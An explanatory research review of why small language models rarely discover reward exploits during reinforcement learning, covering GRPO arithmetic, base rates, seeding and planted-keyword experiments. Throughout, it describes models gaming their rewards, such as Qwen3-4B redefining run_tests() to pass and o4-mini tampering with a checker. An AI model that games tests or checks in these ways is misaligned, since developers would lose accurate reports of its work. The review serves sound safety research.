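# Why small language models rarely find reward exploits on their own

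## What a reward exploit is and how training can find one

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and sometimes a model can score well without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming. It happens in the largest models from leading laboratories, but small models, those with a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), often finish an entire training run with a flawed score without finding the flaw.

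One such flaw appears in *Steering RL Training*, a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on programming problems from Leetcode. Each prompt mentions that a function named run_tests() will evaluate the solution. The scoring program defines that function first, then runs the model's code in the same environment. If the model's code defines its own run_tests(), the new definition replaces the old one. A replacement that returns immediately without checking anything earns full marks. The prompt contains no hint of this, but Qwen3-4B learned to do it in training.

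The proxy reward is the score used in training, which here comes from passing run_tests(). The true reward measures whether the model did the intended task, and it isn't used in training. Here it is Leetcode's full set of tests, which the researchers ran separately on every solution. An exploit is an output that earns the proxy reward without doing the intended task, such as a solution that fails Leetcode's tests and passes only the run_tests() it defines itself. A correct solution that also replaces the tests is not an exploit, although the researchers logged it as an attempt.

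Overwriting the tests breaks a limit that the designers assumed was in place. Other exploits stay within every limit and do what a badly written score rewards instead of what the designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cabinets.

The definition is easiest to apply when the true reward is easy to compute exactly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides such a setting with an arithmetic puzzle, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the puzzle file and the checker file, so it can make the checker approve everything or change the target to a number it can reach. Either way, the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward, which the researchers compute from the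 original puzzle, is 0.

When programs can earn partial credit, researchers have to choose which scores count as an exploit. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) score programs from 0 to 1 and count one as an exploit if it gets at least 0.8 on the proxy reward and less than 0.1 on the true reward. Many programs fall between a clear exploit and a correct solution, because a genuine but buggy attempt can pass a limited set of tests. Such programs made up many of the apparent exploits in one training run described in *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

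The exploit rate is the share of outputs that are exploits, so it depends on which outputs are counted. When Khalifa and colleagues moved from their puzzle to ordinary programming problems, they counted exploits only among solutions that passed the visible tests. If they had counted among all solutions, a model too weak to pass any tests would have had an exploit rate of zero, the same as a model that solved every problem legitimately. The base rate is the exploit rate of the starting model, before any reinforcement learning.

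Onset is the training step at which exploitation passes a stated threshold, and each research group seems to set its own. Beigi and colleagues place onset where exploits make up a quarter of outputs at two checks in a row, while *Steering RL Training* places it where exploits outnumber correct solutions. Onset also depends on the training recipe and chance, as well as the model's initial tendency to exploit, so *SimHack* (2026), which draws on 325 training runs, treats it as a distribution of possible steps to predict.

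### One training step

Many of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each step the current model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. The scoring program gives every rollout a reward. The procedure then works out how each one did relative to its group:

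advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread. The update makes each token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout somewhat more likely in that context if the rollout's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. GRPO compares a rollout only with other rollouts on the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than related methods.

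Two mechanisms limit how much the update changes the model. A cap limits how far one round can move the probability of any token. The KL penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting version, which discourages further drift, though some researchers turn this penalty off.

Suppose the group has sixteen rollouts, as in the run_tests() experiment, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. On a hard problem, fifteen honest attempts fail and one rollout overwrites the tests to pass. The group average is 1/16, so the exploit gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each honest failure gets about −0.26, and the update strongly reinforces the exploit. On an easy problem, where fifteen honest attempts pass and the sixteenth uses the exploit, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't favor the exploit.

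If the problem is hard and all sixteen rollouts fail without using the loophole, the advantages are again all zero. The loophole would have earned full marks, but GRPO calculates advantages only from outputs the model produced. It therefore cannot reinforce an exploit that no rollout contains.

*DeepSeekMath* reports a related limit with honest answers. After GRPO on mathematics, the model's most frequent answer was right more often, but a batch of its samples was no more likely to contain a right answer. The researchers took this to mean that training promoted answers the model could already produce and did little to improve its fundamental ability.

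Training can also lead a model toward an exploit indirectly. A rollout can solve the problem correctly and also define an unnecessary run_tests(). The correct solution earns the reward, but the update reinforces everything in the rollout, including the definition of that function, and so makes an exploit the model has not yet produced more likely. A similar effect may explain why exploits slowly became more common in *Steering RL Training*, even in runs that excluded every detected exploit from the updates.

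### What an exploiter needs

A model may never sample an exploit for any of several reasons. To write the run_tests() exploit on purpose, it has to notice that its score depends on a function with a particular name, and only indirectly on whether the code is right. It has to think of a mechanism, which here is that a later definition in Python replaces an earlier one. It has to write code that runs, with a replacement function that raises no error. And it has to choose to do all this instead of honest work.

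A model can fail at any one of these and still manage the rest. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov put models that already exploited freely into unfamiliar environments. The models sometimes misunderstood what would earn reward, and sometimes tried the first exploit they thought of and gave up when it failed.

Carrying out an exploit can be trivial or very hard. EleutherAI built a collection of coding problems with 26 types of exploit. For the easiest, the model only has to put a certain string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the checker computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the model's code, so the code can replace those inputs with ones whose answers it already has. This is difficult even for strong open models.

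A model's ability to find exploits should be measured separately from its inclination, meaning how readily it uses an exploit it can find. EleutherAI ran its models both with and without a request to look for exploits. A model that uses exploits only when asked to look for them has the ability but not the inclination.

Beigi and colleagues divide the skill slightly differently. They show a model a finished program and ask whether it solves the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass the tests while failing the task. The questions about the tests and the mechanism match noticing and invention. The question about correctness has no counterpart among the four requirements, and a model doesn't strictly need to answer it to exploit a reward, since it can submit an exploit while believing it is a fair solution. They also distinguish having this knowledge from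 using it, since a model that can explain an exploit in detail may still write honest code.

A model can find an exploit by luck, without noticing the flaw in the reward or inventing a way to use it. For example, a model with a harmless habit of adding a small test function to its answers might name the function run_tests() because that name appears in the prompt, and get the reward without understanding why. GRPO reinforces this lucky rollout exactly as it would a deliberate exploit.

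### Unaided discovery and seeding

Unaided discovery means finding an exploit during training without hints, documents or demonstrations that describe it. Yudelson and Ivanov trained their models this way. They did not tell the models that exploits existed, although they ordered the tasks to encourage exploration.

"Unaided" is a matter of degree, though, because the run_tests() prompt names the function that matters, and a model may have read about reward hacking in its original training text. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom note that articles about reward hacking could easily get into that text and may already have done so.

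Seeding means giving a model knowledge or examples of exploits before or during training. The most direct way is to put a hint in the prompt. Golechha and colleagues described three exploits in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task: an object that counts as equal to anything, a command that ends the program before the tests run, and a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed". They also asked the model not to use these exploits. This kind of hint gives the model information, while some other experiments explicitly tell the model to exploit, which also influences its inclination to do so.

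Synthetic document fine-tuning trains knowledge of exploits into the model. Researchers generate many documents that describe exploits, train the model on them as ordinary text, and then start reinforcement learning with nothing about exploits in the prompt. Golechha and colleagues used about 70,000 such documents, written as news stories, research papers and blog posts.

Training documents can convey an attitude as well as facts. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in training environments. One describes a real episode from 2016, in which a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect bonus points, then praises exploit-finding as a foundation of trustworthy AI. Jose and Stastny think the facts and the favourable tone both make a model start exploiting sooner.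 If a model starts exploiting soon after training on such documents, that alone doesn't show whether it had lacked the knowledge or the inclination.

Seeding can also happen by accident, through contaminated demonstrations. Developers often train a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions to their arithmetic puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally tampered with the checker when it could not find an answer. They kept only the solutions that earned the proxy reward, a common practice that also keeps every successful exploit. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining solutions were exploits.

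Researchers who deliberately seed exploits mostly do so because they need exploiting models to study. They want to test monitors that might catch exploits and training changes that might prevent them, and to learn whether exploiting leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary training often doesn't produce such models. EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to. This may also be true of larger models. Yudelson and Ivanov relay a report that Anthropic found it very hard to get its Claude models to discover exploits without documents or prompting.

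In August 2026, EleutherAI trained Qwen3-8B on the UK institute's documents and on 2,973 more about exploits in EleutherAI's own coding problems. It built the resulting model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, to give researchers a starting model whose tendency to exploit they already knew.

*Steering RL Training* avoids hints and documents because exploits outside the laboratory often appear without them. It also raises the concern that, when a setup suggests a wrong answer or supplies faulty tests, a model that goes along may only be following confusing instructions.

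There are three possible explanations for why small models so rarely find exploits on their own. They may be able to produce an exploit, but so seldom that a training run never samples it often enough to reinforce it. They may lack the capability to notice the flaw, devise a way to exploit it, or make that method work. Or they may have the capability but not be inclined to use it. A low base rate is compatible with all three, so it doesn't show which is correct. Another question is whether seeding only brings forward an exploit that the model would have found in a longer run, or produces a different kind of model from one that found the exploit by itself.

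## The view that discovery depends on how often an exploit is sampled

The first explanation is that small models rarely find exploits because they rarely sample them. It needs no theory of what a small model understands or prefers. GRPO reinforces only outputs that the model produces, so discovery depends on p, the probability that a single rollout is an exploit. A model that writes an exploit once in a thousand attempts will write dozens in an ordinary training run, and each one that earns the reward makes the next more likely. If the rate is one in ten million, the model will almost certainly finish the run without writing any. On this view, it would find the same loophole with enough rollouts.

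A language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so any exploit it could write has some chance of being sampled. Khalifa and colleagues found that contaminating about 1% of the demonstrations was enough to bring out tampering in later reinforcement learning, as we would expect if rarity were the whole problem. If only the probability p of sampling the exploit matters, a tenfold increase in p should shorten the time to takeover by a predictable factor, whatever made p low.

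### Waiting for the first exploit

Suppose that p stays fixed and that rollouts are independent of one another. One rollout is not an exploit with probability 1 − p, and N rollouts in a row contain no exploit with probability (1 − p)^N. So

chance of at least one exploit in N rollouts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Let W be the average number of rollouts needed to produce an exploit when each rollout has probability p of being one. The first rollout always happens, and with probability 1 − p it isn't an exploit and the wait starts again. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. The actual wait varies widely around this average. After 1/p rollouts, the chance of having produced an exploit is only about 63%, and reaching 95% takes about three times as many.

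GRPO also needs a group in which the rewards differ. For this calculation let p be the chance that a rollout earns the reward by any means, which on a problem too hard to solve honestly is just the exploit rate. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (Qiao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses these expressions to explain why a period of teaching can speed up the reinforcement learning that follows. The chance of a mixed group rises with p until p reaches one half, then falls as more groups contain only successes. When p is tiny, the chance is close to G times p. With sixteen rollouts and an exploit rate of one in a thousand, about one group in 63 is mixed and so has any contrast to learn from.

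### What one exploit is worth to the update

Suppose k of the G rollouts in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √[(k/G)(1 − k/G)]. Putting these into the formula for the advantage gives

advantage of a successful rollout = √[(G − k) / k]

For the lone exploit among sixteen rollouts described earlier, k is 1 and the advantage is √(G − 1), or about 3.87. If eight honest rollouts in the group also succeed, k is 9 and the advantage drops to √(7/9), or about 0.88. Each honest success also gets 0.88, so the update favors the exploit over the failed rollouts but not over the honest successes.

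Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes the same quantity as √[(1 − p)/p], where p is the success rate, and proves a result that supports the sampling view. If the starting model's success rate is above zero, repeated rounds of GRPO with a KL penalty converge to a higher rate. But the proof uses exact averages over all possible outputs, while a real run has only a few rollouts per problem. The proof also counts honest solutions as successes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the exploit becomes more common.

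*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that a single success also produces a noisy update, because one rollout has to represent all the successful ones the model might have written. Two runs that each sample one exploit early on may therefore receive rather different updates from it.

If this arithmetic matters in practice, exploits should spread more slowly where honest work often succeeds. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B in the run_tests() environment with ten runs per condition. On problems the model initially solved about 20% of the time, exploits took over in all ten runs. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, they took over in six runs, and about 70 steps later on average.

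### From the first exploit to takeover

A model that produces one exploit in a batch is still far from exploiting most of the time. A toy calculation with strong assumptions illustrates how the delay between these two stages might depend on p, the probability of exploiting. On every problem, the model either exploits and earns 1 or makes an honest attempt and earns 0. A single parameter, θ, sets p for all problems through the softmax rule p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ). Training follows the average update exactly, with no sampling noise, cap or KL penalty. The calculation also assumes that p is so small that a group almost never contains two exploits.

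A group then contains a lone exploit with probability of about Gp. When it does, the sixteen advantages together push θ up by √(G − 1), which the procedure divides by G and multiplies by the learning rate, η. The average change in θ per step is therefore about η√(G − 1) × p. Since a small change in θ changes p by about p times as much,

change in p per step ≈ c × p², where c = η√(G − 1)

Doubling p quadruples its growth, because there are twice as many exploits to reinforce and each reinforcement moves p twice as far. The equation is easier to read upside down: 1/p falls by the same amount, c, at every step. So a model that starts at p₀ needs about

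steps to takeover ≈ 1 / (c × p₀)

and a starting rate ten times lower means a run ten times longer. Half of that time goes on the first doubling, from p₀ to 2p₀. Anyone watching the exploit rate would see almost nothing for most of the run and then a sudden rise, although the process is the same throughout.

The time depends less strongly on the starting rate, p₀, when exploits are common enough for several to appear in the same group. Each exploit then gets less credit, as the advantage formula shows. In the limit of very large groups, the time scales with 1/√p₀ instead, so a hundredfold difference in the starting rate would mean only a tenfold difference in time.

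There is some support for the basic 1/p relation outside the toy model. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when success is rare, the average signal GRPO gets from correct answers shrinks in proportion to the success rate. The best experimental evidence is in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, for which Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept an answer that consists only of a curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers planted fourteen such patterns at various rates and multiplied each pattern's frequency by how often the judge accepted it. Across the twelve runs in which a pattern took hold, the logarithm of the onset step fell by 1.03 for each unit rise in the logarithm of that product, where a pure 1/p relation would give exactly 1. Without planting, a run against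 one of the judges more prone to accepting such answers produced 5 relevant responses in 76,800 and no exploitation.

### Eighty steps from one in a thousand

The run_tests() environment from *Steering RL Training* can serve as a worked example because the researchers measured the starting rate. They began with medium and hard Leetcode problems and dropped those that Qwen3-4B solved in all sixteen attempts, leaving 992 for training. Each run had 200 steps, and each step used 16 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 256 rollouts. The model answered without writing out its reasoning first. Passing run_tests() earned most of the reward, and properly formatted code earned a small extra amount.

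Before training, 0.09% of the model's outputs were exploits or attempts at one. At that rate, the first one would appear after about 1,100 rollouts on average (1/0.0009), which is less than five steps, and the chance of at least one in the first twenty steps is 99%. But exploits didn't outnumber correct solutions until between steps 80 and 100. Waiting for the first one therefore explains perhaps a twentieth of the delay, and the rest is the time training took to make exploits more common.

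That conclusion depends on what the 0.09% contains. It includes attempts that failed even the model's own replacement tests, which GRPO would not reinforce. If only one in eighteen of the counted outputs had earned the reward without a correct solution, the average wait for a rewarded exploit would be about 80 steps, and the conclusion would change. Such a low fraction seems unlikely, since a replacement function that does nothing is enough to earn the reward, but the published rate doesn't rule it out.

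After training, the models exploited the loophole on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% they solved the problem but still replaced the tests. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole did so about 0% of the time.

Having the function's name in the prompt made the exploit much easier to find by chance. Without it, a model would have had to guess the exact name run_tests, out of the many names a programmer might choose, for its replacement to have any effect. When the researchers changed run_tests to other names during evaluation, such as verify_answer, the trained models still overwrote whichever function the prompt mentioned, which shows that they had learned to copy a name from the prompt and redefine it.

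Every variant the researchers tried kept the name visible. In one, the prompt added that the function checks test cases and raises an error if any fails. The model still learned to exploit, but its final exploit rate was only about 21%. This was a single run, so the size of the drop may not mean much, but the result raises the possibility that some early "exploits" were the model's attempts to fill in what it took for a missing function.

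If an exploit has a base rate of one in a million, the chance that it appears at least once in the same 200 steps, or 51,200 rollouts, is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^51,200, or about 5%. A 50% chance of seeing one would require about 690,000 rollouts, or 2,700 steps, and the exploit would still have to become more common after that. If time to takeover really scales with 1/p, a rate 900 times lower than Qwen3-4B's means takeover would take about 81,000 steps instead of 90. A 200-step run took the researchers around three hours on four high-end graphics processors, so 81,000 steps would take about seven weeks. Hardly anyone trains a small model for that long, and a research group that stopped at the usual point would report that the model doesn't find exploits.

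The group would not have noticed the difference beforehand either. If 10,000 outputs from a starting model contain no exploit, the rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. It could still be one in 10,000, which is high enough that the exploit might come to dominate the model's outputs in a long training run, or one in a billion, which is too low for that ever to happen.

### Planted keywords

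With a natural exploit, researchers have to take whatever base rate the model happens to have. The AI company Prime Intellect got around this by inventing an exploit so simple that its base rate could be chosen. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the model has to write a short piece of prose, and the reward secretly includes a bonus if a certain word appears in it:

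reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

The hidden score is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, and w sets how much it counts. The prompt doesn't mention the word or the bonus. Nearly all the runs used Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. One run took about half an hour and cost 64 cents.

To vary the base rate, Prime Intellect asked for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. Only some of the words belong in such a story.

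| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The exploits were found in the order the sampling view predicts, but the spacing fits less well. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about four times as long to find, not the 25 times that a 1/p relation predicts. The weaker relation for common exploits may explain part of this. Prime Intellect describes the pattern as steady above about 1%, with each doubling of the base rate cutting three to five steps, and flatter below that. But each halving from "midnight" to "ocean" adds about 15 steps, and the single halving from "copper" to "Tuesday" adds more than 55, so the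 only apparent flattening is between "ocean" and "copper".

The low rates may also be too imprecise to support any curve. All six rates are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests they come from 640 stories, with "Tuesday" appearing once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. A word seen once in 640 stories could easily have a true rate several times higher or far lower.

Prime Intellect attributes the slow start of the rare words to an early search phase. But if the batch of 128 counts individual stories, "Tuesday" should have appeared about once every five steps from the beginning. As with run_tests(), most of the delay came after the first success.

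The post's boldest claim is that any exploit with a probability above zero will eventually take over, and that a low base rate only delays this. The "Tuesday" run supports this down to a rate of about one in 600, even though it stopped just short of the halfway mark. It provides little evidence about a rate of one in a million, at which a run of 100 steps with 128 stories each would have about a 1% chance of containing the word at all.

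#### When the visible task is too easy or too hard

A second set of experiments kept "silver" as the keyword and changed how the visible score worked. The prompts now listed checkable demands, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. When the model had to meet every demand to score anything, its visible score stayed near zero and "silver" reached half of the outputs by step 38. When only the easiest demand counted, or when meeting any one was enough, the visible score was perfect from the start and "silver" took 47 and 51 steps, respectively, to reach that level. When the score averaged all the demands, the model could improve gradually, from 0.67 to 0.95, and "silver" took 58 steps, or 77 when there were seven demands.

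The keyword spread fastest when the honest task was hopeless, somewhat more slowly when it was trivial, and slowest when the model was making steady progress on it. This is because when every rollout in a group gets the same visible score, whether zero or full marks, the keyword is the only difference between them. Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, then makes even a tiny bonus count as much as a large one.

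In one variation, the researchers added a rule that no word contain the letter v. The exploit spread more readily, even though using the keyword "silver" now lowered the visible score. This was apparently because so many words contain a v that the visible score stopped rising.

Instructions also changed when "silver" took over. A system prompt telling the one-billion-parameter model not to write about metals brought the takeover forward from step 64 to step 41, and one permitting it to optimise for any scoring pattern brought it forward to step 51. In the three-billion-parameter version, the ban brought it forward from step 66 to step 53, but with the permission the model hadn't adopted the keyword by step 100. Prime Intellect suggests that a small model handles the "do not" poorly and that mentioning metals at all makes "silver" more likely to appear, which in the sampling view means a higher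 p.

Each of these settings has a single reported result, with no measure of variation across repeated runs, so the difference between 47 and 51 steps is probably noise. The difference between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing. The researchers also report that the spread of hidden rewards within a group peaks when the keyword takes off. This follows from their definition of take-off as the point where half the outputs contain the word, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is largest when both answers are equally common.

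### Whether a rare exploit is only a slow one

The toy calculation has only two options, which makes the view that rare means slow look stronger than it is. If a third option gives a moderate reward, training may move toward that one first. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions and exact averages, so sampling luck plays no part. When the best action started at 5% and the second best at 1%, training came close to the best action within 100 rounds. Swapping the two starting rates made the best action five times rarer, but training then took more than 7,000 rounds to escape the second-best action, a delay about seventy times longer.

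In a coding environment, honest problem-solving may correspond to the second-best action. Groups in which some honest rollouts succeed still produce updates, but those updates can miss a rare kind of success entirely, as *F-GRPO* (2026) shows. Shifting probability among the sampled outputs can also make unsampled successes less likely. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found a similar pattern in practice. After GRPO, the correct solutions to which the starting model had assigned the lowest probability almost never became more likely.

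Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this directly by controlling how rare an action was. They trained tiny language models from scratch on nine million simulated games in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work, so after two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to succeed. The researchers set how often the training games showed a timely switch, then ran reinforcement learning. Switching is the correct action here, not an exploit, but GRPO treats all rewarded outputs alike.

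None of 90 runs learned to use the switch when it appeared in at most 1 of 232 such decisions in the games. Training cut the switch's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key still worked often enough to collect most of the rewards. Training can therefore make a rare action rarer, which the toy calculation doesn't allow for.

The researchers then allowed four to eight times as many attempts at the same rare switch, and 15 of 20 runs learned it. The expected number of groups with at least one rollout that would switch and win predicted success. They calculated this number from the starting model over the whole planned run. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of take-off, 35 gave 50% and 80 gave 90%. This is about the strongest evidence for the sampling view, because an action that had looked undiscoverable turned out to need a larger budget, and a count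 made before training roughly predicted how much larger.

How often an exploit is sampled also explains why two studies of group size seem to conflict. In *SimHack*, exploits appeared earlier when each problem was given more rollouts, which raised the total number of rollouts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that larger groups made take-off less likely, but they kept the total fixed. Larger groups therefore meant fewer groups, and a second rollout that finds the exploit adds little to the first when both are in the same group.

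The count fits Qwen3-4B surprisingly well. At a rate of 0.09%, a 200-step run would contain about 46 groups with an exploit or attempt, and a 400-step run like those of Wong and colleagues would contain about 92. Exploits did become common in all the runs. Some of this agreement must be luck, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the learning rate and other settings change the threshold. The threshold clearly isn't universal. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no pattern took hold unless it started with at least 1.92 rewarded responses per step, about eight times what Qwen3-4B could have been producing when it began to exploit run_tests().

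When Wong and colleagues extended their runs on easier problems from 400 steps to 800, the exploit rate hardly changed, which fits the sampling view less well. The exploit had not taken over four of the ten runs by step 400. If rare exploits only needed more time, one would expect the exploit to take over some of those four by step 800. Perhaps honest success had already made the exploit too rare to recover.

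In *SimHack*, which used the same run_tests() environment with Qwen3-4B and a 0.6-billion-parameter version, the exploit sometimes took much longer to take over a model with a higher base rate than one with a lower rate. In a second environment, where the score depended only on the few examples shown in the prompt, most of the incorrect programs that passed were honest mistakes. Programs that simply listed the expected answers were much rarer at the start but eventually dominated. Something besides frequency decided which behaviour grew, most likely how well it carried over from one problem to the next. Listing the answers works on every problem, unlike a particular mistake in one algorithm.

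### How far a keyword resembles an exploit

Experiments with a planted keyword leave out most of what makes an exploit hard to find. "Tuesday" is a single word that the model sometimes uses even without a bonus. It earns the bonus on every prompt, even in a bad story. The model doesn't have to work out how the scoring works, devise a mechanism or write code that runs. The experiments therefore show what happens once a model produces an exploit at a measurable rate, but not whether it would reach that rate with an exploit it had to invent.

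The run_tests() exploit falls somewhere in between, because models habitually add test functions and can hit on the exploit by luck. This may be why its base rate is as high as one in a thousand. No similar habit leads to an exploit that swaps the checker's inputs for ones with known answers.

Unlike a keyword, a real exploit can be a skill that the model carries over from one problem to others. In one run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the alternative tool on a certain obstacle during training. Its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from the other obstacles to try something else after repeated failure. A model that finds an exploit on one easy problem could likewise learn to use it on many harder ones, so counting exploits problem by problem may underestimate how likely discovery is.

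The larger difficulty is that p doesn't capture why an exploit is rare. Suppose an exploit takes three separate insights and a small model has each of them once in a hundred attempts, independently. The exploit then appears once in a million rollouts, and the formulas treat it the same as a single word with that probability. At a rate of one in 10^30, "too rare to sample" and "unable to do it" describe the same model. The claim that no output has a probability of zero is also false for some real runs. The *SimHack* runs drew each token only from the most likely candidates that together make up 95% of the probability, so an exploit that needed a less likely token could never appear. Distinguishing a rare exploit from an impossible one requires a test that doesn't depend on the model producing it spontaneously, such as showing the model the checker and asking for a way around it.

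## The view that small models lack the capability to find exploits

On the capability view, most small models either can't identify the flaw in their reward or can't write code to exploit it, so more rollouts do little to help them find exploits. If this is right, exploits should be almost absent below some level of ability and common above it, and training a small model somewhat longer should not be enough for it to catch up.

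The idea goes back to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which studied simulated agents instead of language models. The agents steered cars through highway traffic, set social-distancing rules in an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Each agent was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments and trained networks of many sizes on each, varying the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

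| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did larger networks earn less true reward? | Was there a phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration is too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes is too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health costs count too little | No | No |
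| Epidemic | Political costs don't count | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Shooting carries a penalty | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Yes | No |

Under five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell sharply at a particular size, and the agent's behaviour changed at that size too. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

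### The car that never merges

The clearest phase transition came from a highway with an on-ramp. A program that imitates human drivers controls most of the cars, and the network controls the rest. The network sets the acceleration of each car it controls, based on the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the traffic's average speed, which sounds like nearly the same thing.

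Small networks learned to merge the automated cars, which slowed the cars on the main road a little. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars so that they never merged, and traffic on the main road didn't have to slow down. Suppose ten cars on the main road drive at 25 metres per second while one waits on the ramp. The average speed is 22.7. If the eleventh car merges and everyone drives at 22, the average is lower, so the proxy reward is higher when the car stays on the ramp. But the average commute is much longer, because the stopped car never reaches its destination.

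The epidemic transition looks less like cheating, because the larger networks were better at the task the proxy described. They imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before hospitals showed signs of an outbreak, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward also includes the political cost of imposing rules that the public sees no reason for, but the proxy left that cost out.

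In the insulin task, the true reward fell as networks grew, but without any transition. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk further by giving more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded the agent for staying alive without shooting was mostly harmless. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the game keeps running, but this didn't make the true reward fall as networks grew.

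Since a bigger network isn't always a more capable agent, Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions, and the quality of its information. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The proxy apparently underweighted smooth movement in the same way as in their network-size experiment, where the true reward had not declined. In the traffic task, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. A finer step lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic task, testing more of the population gave the agent better information, but the true reward fell slightly while the proxy reward changed little.

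These results became a standard reference for the claim that exploitation grows with ability. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites them in arguing that rewards will become harder to specify as models improve. The paper also describes what it calls situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its training, including how people will judge its output. The traffic networks had no use for this ability, but a model that has it could reason directly about flaws in its reward. Of the four requirements for an exploit, situational awareness would help most with noticing that a model can score well without doing the task.

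### Unable to represent an exploit, or unable to reach it

Pan and colleagues say they varied optimisation power, which they define as the effective search space of policies available to the agent. This definition covers two different limits. A small network may be unable to represent the exploit with any setting of its parameters, or training may never reach a setting that produces it. Extra training steps can only help the agent reach a behaviour, while a finer choice of accelerations makes new behaviours possible. Network size could affect either limit, so a phase transition with size doesn't show which one the small networks had met.

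In the highway case, the small network could probably have performed the exploit but didn't find it during training. Braking hard all the time requires only a constant output, which even the smallest network could produce. That surely includes the network Pan and colleagues used as their example of acceptable driving on this task, which had a single layer of four hidden units. But the version of the exploit that earns a high proxy reward might require more care about where the car stops. One could check by training a small network to imitate the larger one and then continuing to train it on the proxy reward. If the small network kept the exploit, that would show its size didn't make the exploit impossible.

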